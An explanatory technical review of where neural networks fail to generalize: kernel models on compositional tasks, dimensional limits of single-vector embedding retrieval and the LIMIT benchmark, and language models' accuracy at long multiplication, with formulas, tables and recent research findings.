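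Adding up numbers is enough for some tasks. Suppose a café charges $5 for tea and a scone, $6 for tea and a brownie, and $7 for coffee and a scone. If each total is the drink's price plus the cake's price, coffee and a brownie must cost $7 + $6 − $5 = $8. Any individual prices that fit the three known totals give this answer.

Adding up does not work for deciding whether two items belong to the same group. Let A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another. The training pairs show that A matches B, B matches C, D matches E and E matches F, and also that some items from different groups don't match. The test includes four new pairs: A with C, D with F, A with F, and D with C. If a positive output means "same group", the model needs

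$$f_1(A)+f_2(C)>0,\quad f_1(D)+f_2(F)>0,\quad f_1(A)+f_2(F)<0,\quad f_1(D)+f_2(C)<0$$

This is impossible, as with the word weights for "not bad", because the sum of the same four numbers would have to be both positive and negative.

A kernel model with suitable features can still learn every training pair by giving each one its own adjustment, but these adjustments do not affect new pairs. The restriction therefore applies to how the model generalizes from its training data, not to which answers it can represent.

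A kernel model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks similar. It can decide which of two items ranks higher by subtracting one rank from the other, but it cannot, in general, multiply two hidden values. It would probably also fail on a new pair of lookup tables, because the second table has to act on the letter that the first one produces.

### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

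Even when a sum would solve the task, a kernel model may learn the wrong sum. One cause is what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorization leak. Training tends to find the smallest weights that fit the data, so the model uses all the available features, including those for specific pairs, which contribute nothing when the pair is new.

For example, suppose a model learns to add numbers between −4 and 4, and each training pair includes a zero. Features for the first number make up 40% of the representation, features for the second number make up another 40%, and features for specific pairs make up the remaining 20%. For the training pair (3, 0), the model gets 2 from the feature for 3 and 1 from the feature for the pair, for the correct total of 3. For the new pair (3, 3), it gets 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 6.

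In general, when the values average zero, the model multiplies the correct sum of a new pair by

$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

where S is the share of the representation for each single part and p is how many of the values appear in training with every other value. In the example, S is 0.4 and p is 1, so m is two thirds. With four such values, m rises to 0.89. If the representation has no features for specific pairs, S is 0.5 and m is exactly 1.

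Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same kind of shrinkage in three types of image network, including a transformer, trained to add values assigned to pictures. The networks' predictions were too close to zero, though usually less so when the training pairs were more varied. But the formula did not predict the exact amount of shrinkage in the convolutional networks they checked, whose features changed during training.

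The other failure, shortcut bias, appeared in a task where a context determines which of two features to use. In context 1, the answer is the category of feature 1, and in context 2 it is the category of feature 2. The hardest version leaves out every training example in which feature 1 is in category 2 and feature 2 is in category 1.

| Category of feature 1 | Category of feature 2 | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | Used for |
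|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | training |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | training |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | training |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | test |

A model that answers "1" in context 1 and "2" in context 2 is right on two thirds of the training examples and wrong on every test example. Kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the test, depending on which features were strongest. The image networks scored below chance. When the researchers left out fewer combinations, the context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, and the image networks did better than chance.

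These limits do not apply to all neural networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained networks with small starting weights, whose features change a great deal during training. These networks learned to recognize new pairs from the same group. Each artificial neuron came to respond in the same way to all items in a group, so what it had learned about A and B also worked for A and C. A convolutional network partly did the same with images of digits, but only when the two digits did not lie directly on top of each other. The researchers did not test large language models.

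### When more data and larger networks help

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, present the best case for scale. They trained ordinary multilayer networks, which have no special parts for combining things, on tasks built from a set of modules. In their main experiment, each module is a matrix Θ<sub>k</sub>, and a task combines a few of them with strengths z<sub>k</sub>:

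$$y=\Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k\,\Theta_k\,x\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a matrix shared by all tasks. The network receives x and a description of the task and must produce y. The researchers trained it on some combinations of modules and tested it on others.

Performance on new combinations improved with more training tasks and, when there were enough tasks, with larger networks. With 16 modules and up to three in each task, the networks accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. They did about as well when the description was a sentence as when it listed the strengths directly, and reached 97% when it contained only worked examples. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than the ordinary networks.

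Redhardt and colleagues explain why larger networks might not use their extra capacity to memorize the training tasks. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules per task, so memorizing them all soon takes an enormous network. But the researchers prove that a network can approximate every task with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. They do not prove that training will find this solution.

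Exact equivalence can't explain these results, because Redhardt and colleagues' definition requires different combinations to produce different functions. But their test is less demanding than Pruthi and colleagues' in two ways. It gives credit for nearly correct answers, whereas an answer on the string tasks scored zero if one letter was wrong. The modules are also added together before a single nonlinear step, while each lookup table acts on the output of the one before. Redhardt and colleagues got similar results, with 82% to 92% accuracy, on a task that required choosing actions in a grid according to combined preferences. Neither experiment shows that scaling up direct models would help them apply a new sequence of lookup tables.

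Redhardt and colleagues also found that scale helps only if every module appears in training and the modules don't fall into separate sets that are never combined with each other. With separate sets, different rules for combining modules could fit the training data equally well. Performance held up when a few modules were used much more often than the rest, but dropped noticeably when a few were very rare.

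Variety also mattered in Uselis and colleagues' image experiments. In the basic settings, accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on new combinations of properties. They also prove that if a network represents an image as a sum of separate contributions from each property, two combinations for each value of a property can be enough for perfect generalization.

Researchers can check such conditions in artificial data because they choose the parts themselves. For most real data, nobody has a complete list of the parts or the ways they combine. Redhardt and colleagues leave open how to identify real training sets that are varied enough.

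## Search systems that store each document as one vector

An embedding model turns a text into a vector of fixed length, often between about 400 and 4,000 numbers. A search system can compute a vector for every document in advance and store it. When a query arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and takes the dot product of that vector with each document vector (it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results). It returns the k documents with the highest dot products. CLIP compares images with captions in much the same way.

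This method is called single-vector retrieval. Vectors of a given length cannot produce every possible set of results, but the standard benchmarks hardly test this. In 2025, embedding models that did well on other benchmarks scored very low on one that did test it.

### Sets of documents that no query can return

Suppose each vector is a single number, and three documents have the numbers a < b < c. A query q gives them the scores qa, qb and qc. If q is positive, the top two documents are b and c. If q is negative, they are a and b. No query returns a and c as the top two. On a test with one query for each pair of documents, the system could still find 5 of the 6 relevant documents, or 83%.

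A vector of two numbers is a point in a plane. Nearly all current models use vectors of length 1, which puts the points on a circle, so the top two documents for any query are neighbors on that circle. With 46 documents, only 46 of the 1,035 possible pairs can therefore be the top two results.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, describe the general case with a concept called sign rank. They write the correct answers as a table M with a row for each query and a column for each document, using +1 for relevant documents and −1 for the rest. The dot products form a table of the same shape, and vectors of d numbers can produce exactly those tables whose rank is at most d. The sign rank of M is the lowest rank of any table B with the same pattern of signs:

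$$\operatorname{rank}_{\pm}M=\min\{\operatorname{rank}B : \operatorname{sign}B_{ij}=M_{ij}\ \text{for all } i,j\}$$

The minimum vector length needed to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one is either the table's sign rank or one less. Since sign rank can be arbitrarily high, for any vector length there is some set of queries that no embedding model using vectors of that length can answer perfectly.

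For short lists of results, however, the sign rank is small. If no query has more than k relevant documents, it is at most 2k + 1, however many documents there are. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, trace this result to 1985. For pairs, four numbers per document are enough. One way to do it is to number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents i and j, let s = i + j and p = ij, and use the query (2sp, −s² − 2p, 2s, −1). The score of document t is then

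$$p^2-(t-i)^2(t-j)^2$$

which is p² for documents i and j and lower for all others. For documents 1 and 3, the query is (24, −22, 8, −1), and the first four documents score 9, 8, 9 and 0.

### How far apart the scores can be

This solution is useless in practice. In a collection of 50,000 documents, a query for documents 49,997 and 49,999 gives each a score of about 6 quintillion, and document 49,998 scores exactly one less, a difference that any rounding would erase.

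In a later version of their paper, Weller and colleagues therefore use a bound that requires a gap between the scores. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and every relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. If some query can return each set of k documents out of n, then

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

The query vectors for two different sets of documents must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap, and only a limited number fit in d dimensions. With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, being able to retrieve any pair from a million documents takes at least 12 numbers per vector. For any set of 1,000, it takes at least 3,296, close to the 4,096 that the largest models use.

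The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because longer vectors would not solve the problem. *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, by Wang, Yin and colleagues, shows that in a large collection, no vector length can give every set of k documents a gap larger than about 1/√k. For sets of 1,000 this limit is about 0.03, so they cannot all have a gap of 0.2.

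Bangachev and colleagues prove that vectors with length proportional to k log(n/k) can come close to the largest possible gap. For pairs (k = 2), going from a million documents to a billion increases this length by only about half. They suggest this explains how vectors of about 1,000 numbers can work for collections of billions of items.

### Vectors fitted directly to the answers

Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment, without a language model. They gave each document and each possible pair of documents its own adjustable vector, and trained these vectors directly on the correct answers. They then added documents until training could no longer get every pair right, which happened at about 10 documents for vectors of 4 numbers, 36 for 10 numbers, 120 for 20 and 626 for 45.

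They fitted a curve to these points and extrapolated it to estimate the largest collection in which vectors of a given size could cover all pairs of documents. The estimate was 4 million documents for vectors of 1,024 numbers and 250 million for vectors of 4,096. They concluded that even the largest vectors in use could not cover all pairs in a web-scale collection, and that real models would do worse because such models cannot fit their vectors to the test.

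But four numbers are enough for any number of documents if the gap can be tiny, and the experiment did not require a particular gap. The failure at 10 documents therefore came from the training. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with two measures of error. The required length again grew with the number of documents under the measure Weller and colleagues had used, but it stayed close to five numbers under one that judges each query-document pair separately. The extrapolated figures therefore describe one training method rather than a limit on all embedding models.

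### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT from very simple statements. Each document lists things a person likes, such as "Jon Durben likes Quokkas and Apples", though the real lists are longer, up to about 50 items. Each query, such as "Who likes Quokkas?", has exactly two relevant documents.

The dataset has 50,000 documents and 1,000 queries, but all the relevant documents come from a group of 46. The queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of these documents, and each of the 46 is relevant to about 43 queries. A small version of the dataset contains only these 46 documents.

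The usual measure is recall, the share of relevant documents that appear among the top results. The table also gives average scores on BEIR, a widely used collection of retrieval tests.

| Model | Numbers per vector | BEIR score | LIMIT, top 2 | LIMIT, top 100 | Small LIMIT, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 62.8 | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 62.7 | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
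| GritLM | 4,096 | 57.4 | 2.4% | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 57.1 | 1.3% | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 56.4 | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 55.2 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | several vectors | – | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | keyword search | – | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Qwen3 has the highest BEIR score of the six single-vector models but the second-lowest score on LIMIT. On the small version of LIMIT, picking two documents at random would find 4.3% of the relevant ones on average.

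GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which stores a vector for each token of a document. It matches each query vector with the most similar document vector and adds up the similarities, so "quokkas" in the query can match "quokkas" in the document directly. BM25 scores documents by the query words they contain. In effect, it represents each document as a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, which makes the vector far longer than an embedding model's.

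BM25 scored high because the query and the relevant documents use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models.

### Why standard benchmarks rarely reach the limit

Judging which documents are relevant to a query takes a lot of work, so benchmarks have few queries compared with the number of possible sets of results. QUEST, for example, has 3,357 queries with 20 relevant documents each, from a collection of 325,000. That collection contains about 7 × 10<sup>91</sup> possible sets of 20 documents. A model that could return only a tiny fraction of these sets might still return every one that the benchmark requires.

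In most benchmarks, the sets of documents relevant to different queries also overlap very little. Weller and colleagues measured this by adding up each query's overlap with every other query. The average total was 28.5 for LIMIT, 0.4 for SciFact, 0.1 for HotpotQA and 0 for Natural Questions, where no two queries shared a relevant document.

Short vectors can handle tests in which no two queries share a relevant document. If each query has its own two documents, their vectors can lie next to each other on a circle with the query's vector between them, so two numbers per vector are enough for any number of queries. In the accuracy formula from the first section, such a test puts no weight on the sets of documents that short vectors cannot return. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 100%, although a real model may score far below it.

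In the first version of the paper, Weller and colleagues built four variants of LIMIT to test the effect of overlap. In the disjoint variant, no two queries share a document. In the cycle variant, each query shares one document with the next. The random variant draws pairs from all possible combinations, and the dense variant is LIMIT itself. The table shows recall in the top 100 for each. The dense scores differ somewhat from those in the previous table.

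| Model | Disjoint | Cycle | Random | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 20.9% | 17.8% | 22.7% | 4.5% |
| E5-Mistral | 38.8% | 36.6% | 40.4% | 4.8% |
| GritLM | 63.2% | 56.6% | 61.8% | 10.4% |
| Promptriever | 63.6% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 19.4% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 70.1% | 65.3% | 71.1% | 61.8% |
| BM25 | 96.6% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 93.0% |

The dense version is much harder for single-vector models, but the number of combinations may not be the reason. A relevant document in that version has to be findable by about 43 different items on its list, compared with one in the disjoint version. A model may struggle to fit a long list into one vector whether or not the items form every possible pair.

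The disjoint scores are also evidence against a purely geometric explanation. Two numbers per vector would be enough for the disjoint version, but Promptriever uses 4,096 and its top 100 results still missed over a third of the relevant documents.

### Dimension, unfamiliar text and the query encoder

Embedding models don't usually train on text like LIMIT's long lists of likes. To check whether this explained the low scores, Weller and colleagues fine-tuned a model on similar examples with different items. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, the model's top two results still included only 1.0% of the relevant documents, and its top 100 included 11.2%. They concluded that unfamiliar text was not the cause.

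When trained on the test queries themselves, the model reached 96.5% in the top two, and 85.5% even with vectors of 32 numbers. The vectors were therefore long enough for a much higher score, but the model failed to generalize to new items.

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, likewise argue that dimension alone cannot explain the failures, because vectors of 2k + 1 numbers are enough. They do consider unfamiliar text a major cause, along with a mismatch between what the models treat as similar and what LIMIT counts as relevant. Fine-tuning substantially improved recall in their experiments, but single-vector models still performed much worse than multi-vector ones.

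Shortening the vectors lowers the scores. Gemini's recall in the top 100 falls from 10.0% with 3,072 numbers to 3.6% with 512 and zero with 32. But shortening a trained model's vectors also discards information stored in them, so this doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Qwen3 gains almost nothing from longer vectors, scoring 4.6% with 1,024 numbers and 4.8% with 4,096.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested document vectors separately from the query encoder, the part of the system that turns a query into a vector. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best possible vector for each query. Across 20 datasets from LIMIT, BEIR and BRIGHT (a benchmark of questions that require reasoning), these ideal query vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents in nearly every case. Actual query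 encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%.

This ceiling would be high even if the document vectors were random. With random 768-dimensional vectors of length 1, adding the vectors of two relevant documents gives a query vector that scores about 1 with each of them, while the highest-scoring of 50,000 other documents typically scores about 0.2. A high ceiling therefore shows that the vectors have enough dimensions, but not that they contain the information a query encoder needs to handle new queries.

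Wikum and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Qwen3 model on 70% of LIMIT's queries. It learned those perfectly but found only 6.8% of the relevant documents for the remaining queries, although all of those documents had appeared in training. The multi-vector model found 99.8%. On BRIGHT, the fine-tuned Qwen3 model averaged 98.2% on training queries and 24.5% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues note that part of this gap may come from their fine-tuning method, and that better query encoders may exist.

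They also prove that a good query encoder can be hard to learn even if a small network can represent it. In their artificial task, the correct documents depend on the parity of certain groups of keywords in the query. A learner that uses only averages over the training data, as gradient descent does under some conditions, needs exponentially many averages to do noticeably better than guessing, but an algorithm that solves equations from individual examples finds the rule quickly.

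Multi-vector models store many more numbers per document, so their advantage could partly come from size. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work had left open whether a single vector of the same total size could do nearly as well, and argues that the multi-vector design is more expressive.

### Whether real searches reach the limit

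Weller and colleagues expect the limit to matter more as people give search systems more complicated instructions. A query like "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels" joins two groups of documents that may have nothing else in common, and queries written for AI search agents can have five or more conditions. With enough conditions, a query could pick out almost any set of documents. This argument relies on examples of possible queries rather than records of actual searches. Even Core17, a benchmark with detailed instructions, had an average overlap of only 0.6 between queries, compared with LIMIT's 28.5.

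Wikum and colleagues' results suggest that most existing benchmark queries do not reach the geometric limit. The clear exception was a collection of COVID-19 searches, where half the queries had at least 529 relevant documents. A search for everything on a topic is therefore more likely to reach the limit than a question answered by one or two documents.

Search systems often store vectors in compressed form, and when documents have similar scores, rounding can change which one comes first. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, found that rounding a model's numbers changed the top result for between 14% and 46% of queries, even when the model's classification accuracy stayed the same. The top result is certain to stay first only if its lead is more than twice the largest rounding error.

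Many systems use embedding search only to select candidates. A slower model then reads the candidates together with the query and ranks them. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries from the small version of LIMIT at once, and it answered every query correctly. But such a model can only rank the documents it receives. On the full dataset, the best single-vector model left more than 80% of the relevant documents out of its top 100.

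## Language models multiplying long numbers

A language model can answer a multiplication question directly, write out its working first, or call a calculator. A limit on answering directly may not apply to the other two methods. In 2023, the accuracy of the best models collapsed when each number grew from three digits to four. By 2026, some models could multiply nine-digit numbers.

### Long multiplication as a graph of small steps

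To work out 47 × 83 on paper, a person multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, adds up the results in columns and carries. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, so that a<sub>0</sub> is 7 and a<sub>1</sub> is 4. Then the total t<sub>k</sub> of column k, the carry r<sub>k</sub> out of it and the digit c<sub>k</sub> of the answer are as follows, where the half-brackets mean rounding down, and missing digits and the carry into the first column count as zero:

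$$t_k=r_{k-1}+\sum_{i=0}^{k}a_i\,b_{k-i},\qquad r_k=\lfloor t_k/10\rfloor,\qquad c_k=t_k-10\,r_k$$

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 3 = 21 | 0 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Tens | 7 × 8 + 4 × 3 = 68 | 2 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 7 | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| Thousands | none | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) represents long multiplication as a computation graph, in which each number is a point with arrows from the numbers used to compute it. Multiplying two n-digit numbers requires n² products of single digits, which is 4 for two-digit numbers, 16 for four-digit numbers and 81 for nine-digit numbers. The longest chain of arrows also grows, because a carry can travel through every column.

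Long multiplication is at least as hard as parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, because multiplication can count the 1s. For example, 1011 times 1111 is 1,123,221, and the middle digit is 3 because that column adds up all four digits of 1011. For longer strings, extra zeros between the digits leave room for larger counts. A single-pass transformer that stores numbers with a fixed number of bits cannot compute parity at every length, so it can't work out the middle digit of every product directly from the two factors. This proof doesn't rule out success on four-digit numbers, and it no longer applies if precision can grow with length. Dziri and colleagues note that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express.

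### Digits that shallow rules can predict

The last digit of 47 × 83 depends only on 7 × 3. The first digit is probably 3, because 40 × 80 is 3,200. Of the 100 products of a number in the forties and a number in the eighties, 78 start with 3 and 22 start with 4.

Dziri and colleagues measured how much such rules reveal, using relative information gain. This is the share of the uncertainty H about an output digit Y that disappears once some input digits X are known:

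$$\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

For two four-digit numbers, with the answer padded to eight digits, the values are:

| Digit of the answer | Known digits | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | last digit of both numbers | 1.000 |
| Last | last digit of one number | 0.223 |
| Second to last | last digit of both numbers | 0.101 |
| Second | first digit of both numbers | 0.088 |
| First | first digit of both numbers | 0.793 |
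| First | first digit of one number | 0.199 |

No pair of input digits reached 0.01 for any of the four middle digits. As expected from these figures, GPT-4 and its predecessors often got the outer digits right in answers that were wrong overall.

Models also seem to learn the outer digits first. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The models learned the units digit and the highest digits early, then the remaining digits from highest to lowest, even when the researchers changed the order in which the models wrote the digits. The researchers attribute this to models first fitting the strongest correlations in the data, which then makes weaker ones usable.

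A language model's wrong answer to a multiplication problem can be close to the right one. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small language models 16,991 multiplication problems to answer without writing out steps. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random wrong digits. The effect was weaker in two related models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models. A test that accepted answers within 2% would make Qwen3.5-2B look much better at multiplication than one that required every digit to be correct.

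### What *Faith and Fate* found in 2023

When Dziri and colleagues asked for products of two three-digit numbers, GPT-4 got 59% right and ChatGPT 55%. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4 got only 4% right, according to Dziri's own summary of the work (2023). Including worked examples in the prompt, with every step written out, raised GPT-4's three-digit score to 92%, but its score on the hardest problems stayed near zero.

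The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, giving it only the questions and answers. It became nearly perfect on new products of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training with written steps produced the same pattern. Continuing to train long after the scores had stopped improving did not help either, and it cost $50,000 for the version without written steps.

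To find out how the model got its correct answers, Dziri and colleagues counted how often each step in the computation graph, together with all the steps leading to it, had appeared in the training data. These partial computations had appeared significantly more often for problems the model answered correctly than for problems it got wrong. They take this as a sign that the model matches pieces of remembered calculations instead of applying a general procedure.

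This evidence is only a correlation. Numbers with several zeros, for example, may lead to more common partial computations and also be easier to multiply by any method. The model was also tested on products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from the fine-tuning data. In 82.3% of its correct answers, the written steps contained at least one mistake. A wrong partial product nearly always changes the total, so these answers can't have depended entirely on the steps. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model remembered many of the products from pretraining. It might also have computed them without using the written steps.

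### Whether errors compound

Dziri and colleagues also argue that errors compound. Suppose a calculation has n steps, each step fails independently with probability ε, and any mistake spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With a 1% chance of error per step, this is 85% for 16 steps, 44% for 81 and 2% for 400. The paper proves a version of this that allows for a small chance of mistakes canceling out. It also proves a version for calculations in which each step uses the result of the previous one. If c is the largest chance of getting back to a correct value after a mistake, the success rate s<sub>n</sub> satisfies

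$$s_n\le(1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1}+c$$

and the bound approaches c/(c + ε) as n grows. Dziri and colleagues conclude that transformers will quickly fail as problems get larger.

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on a constant error rate, little chance of recovery and, in the first version, independent errors. GPT-4's scores don't fit these assumptions well. It scored 59% on multiplying two three-digit numbers, which takes nine single-digit multiplications. If errors were independent, that score would mean it did each of the nine correctly 94.3% of the time. At that rate, it should get 39% of four-digit problems right, which take 16 such multiplications, but it got 4%. For independent errors to explain the drop, the four-digit problems would need about six times as many steps as the three-digit ones. GPT-4 probably had no reliable way to do some parts of the larger problems,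 rather than just making occasional mistakes.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested the assumption of independence more directly, on addition. They gave leading models 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Two kinds of mistake explained 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92% by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% by GPT-5:

- In a close carry error, a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or it adds up to 10 and the model doesn't carry. These errors were largely consistent with independence, so a sum with n such columns comes out right with probability of about (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.
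- In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by a few places. A single shift can ruin the whole answer. How often this happened rose and fell regularly with the length of the numbers, which may come from the way models split long numbers into tokens of several digits.

Because of the second kind, models were sometimes better at adding longer numbers than shorter ones. This could not happen if every extra digit added the same independent risk of error.

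*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures the difficulty of a problem by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of nonzero digits. Accuracy fell steeply as this measure increased and was often close to zero above 100, the value for two five-digit numbers without zeros. This happened whether the models received the numbers as text, images or audio, even though they recognized the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. Accuracy therefore declines with the amount of calculation, but the decline alone doesn't establish that the errors are independent.

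The assumption about recovery matters most for systems that check their work. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake, and a system that has made one has a 50% chance of repairing it at the next step. Dziri and colleagues' second bound on accuracy then levels off at 0.5/0.51, or 98%, however long the calculation. A lower error rate also helps. Even without recovery, a system that makes a mistake in one step out of 4,000 would get about 90% of 400-step calculations right.

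### Why ordinary training missed the middle digits

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with all digits written units first. With ordinary training on questions and answers, the model got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer model did no better.

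The model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third lowest. It never learned the other four. Those four are nearly the same digits for which Dziri and colleagues found that no pair of input digits helps. The fourth-lowest digit, for example, depends on 10 of the 16 digit products. Bai and colleagues call such dependencies long-range because the model has to combine digits from many places in the text. They found that training had converged on a solution that lacked them.

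They then used two methods to get the same two-layer architecture to learn the task. The first, implicit chain of thought, starts with training examples that include the partial products and running sums. Each pass through the data removes eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and answer remain. The final model multiplied new pairs of numbers with 100% accuracy without writing out any steps. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions in the text, and its second layer collected the results needed for each digit of the answer.

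The second method used no written steps. Bai and colleagues added a term to the measure of error, so that the model also had to predict the total t<sub>k</sub> of each column, including the carry:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}(z_k-t_k)^2$$

Here z<sub>k</sub> is the model's prediction of the total (the paper averages this term over two parts of the network), and λ is the term's weight. The column total determines both the digit and the next carry. Accuracy rose to 99%. The extra targets probably help by rewarding partial progress, as a label after every bit seems to do for parity.

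The original failure therefore came from training, since the architecture could represent a solution. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* instead attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate information, but the successful models had the same architecture as the one that failed. Bai and colleagues' statement that scaling does not help is also too broad, since they cite another team's two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

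*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the dependencies are long only because transformers receive the numbers as a single line of text. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 learned parameters can do the multiplication. That network has the helpful layout built in, so its success doesn't show what a language model would learn from text.

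### How written steps change the limit

A language model runs through its layers once for each token it writes, so writing 100 tokens takes 100 passes in sequence. The limits that theorems place on a single pass therefore don't apply to the whole process.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't track the order of five cups in one pass for move sequences of every length. If the model writes down the order after each move, each new order depends only on the previous one and the next move. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible rearrangements, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every case. The number of written steps grows with the number of moves, but the work in each step stays the same.

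Theorists have extended this idea to Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer that read and write one symbol at a time on a tape. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, chain of thought makes transformers strictly more powerful. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) compare their result with earlier ones by Merrill and Sabharwal, Li and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues. The table shows how each construction grows when it simulates a Turing machine for t steps.

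| Construction | Written tokens | Layers | Bits per number | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | t | fixed | log t | fixed |
| Li and colleagues | t log t | fixed | fixed | t (log t)² |
| Jiang and colleagues | exponential in t | fixed | t | fixed |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | t | log t | log log t | (log t)³ |

The first construction looks the most economical, but it uses a simplified kind of attention that picks out the best-matching positions exactly. The other three use the kind found in real models. A chain of thought of polynomial length can solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. Long multiplication is well within this limit, since its number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Dziri and colleagues' training examples were about 250 tokens long with written steps and 20 without.

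These theorems show that suitable learned values exist, but Brösamle and Eckstein stress that training may not find them. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a standard search procedure. Models that wrote one long chain failed once it passed a certain length, whereas models of the same size that regularly replaced their notes with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Larger models handled long chains better, but storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference.

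The model must also be able to do each written step in one pass. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that got single-digit products and their trailing zeros right. But its written format required it to add as many as nine numbers at once, and it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. The paper concludes that six layers can't represent such a sum. A failed training run can't establish that, but adding the numbers two at a time would be an obvious remedy, since the model was nearly perfect at sums of two numbers.

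### Models in 2026, with and without help

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, got 90.6% of four-digit products right without written steps when the prompt included ten solved examples. GPT-4 got 4% right in 2023, although its prompt had no examples. Much smaller models remain weak. In Bolton and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of three-digit products right.

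Models do better when they can write out their working. In an informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) asked language models for seven products, five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 correctly. Seven products are very few, and the answer to the hardest may well appear in training data because its two numbers are so distinctive. The comparison with May 2025, when no model got that product right, is also unreliable because the software had rounded the expected answer and could have marked a correct response as wrong.

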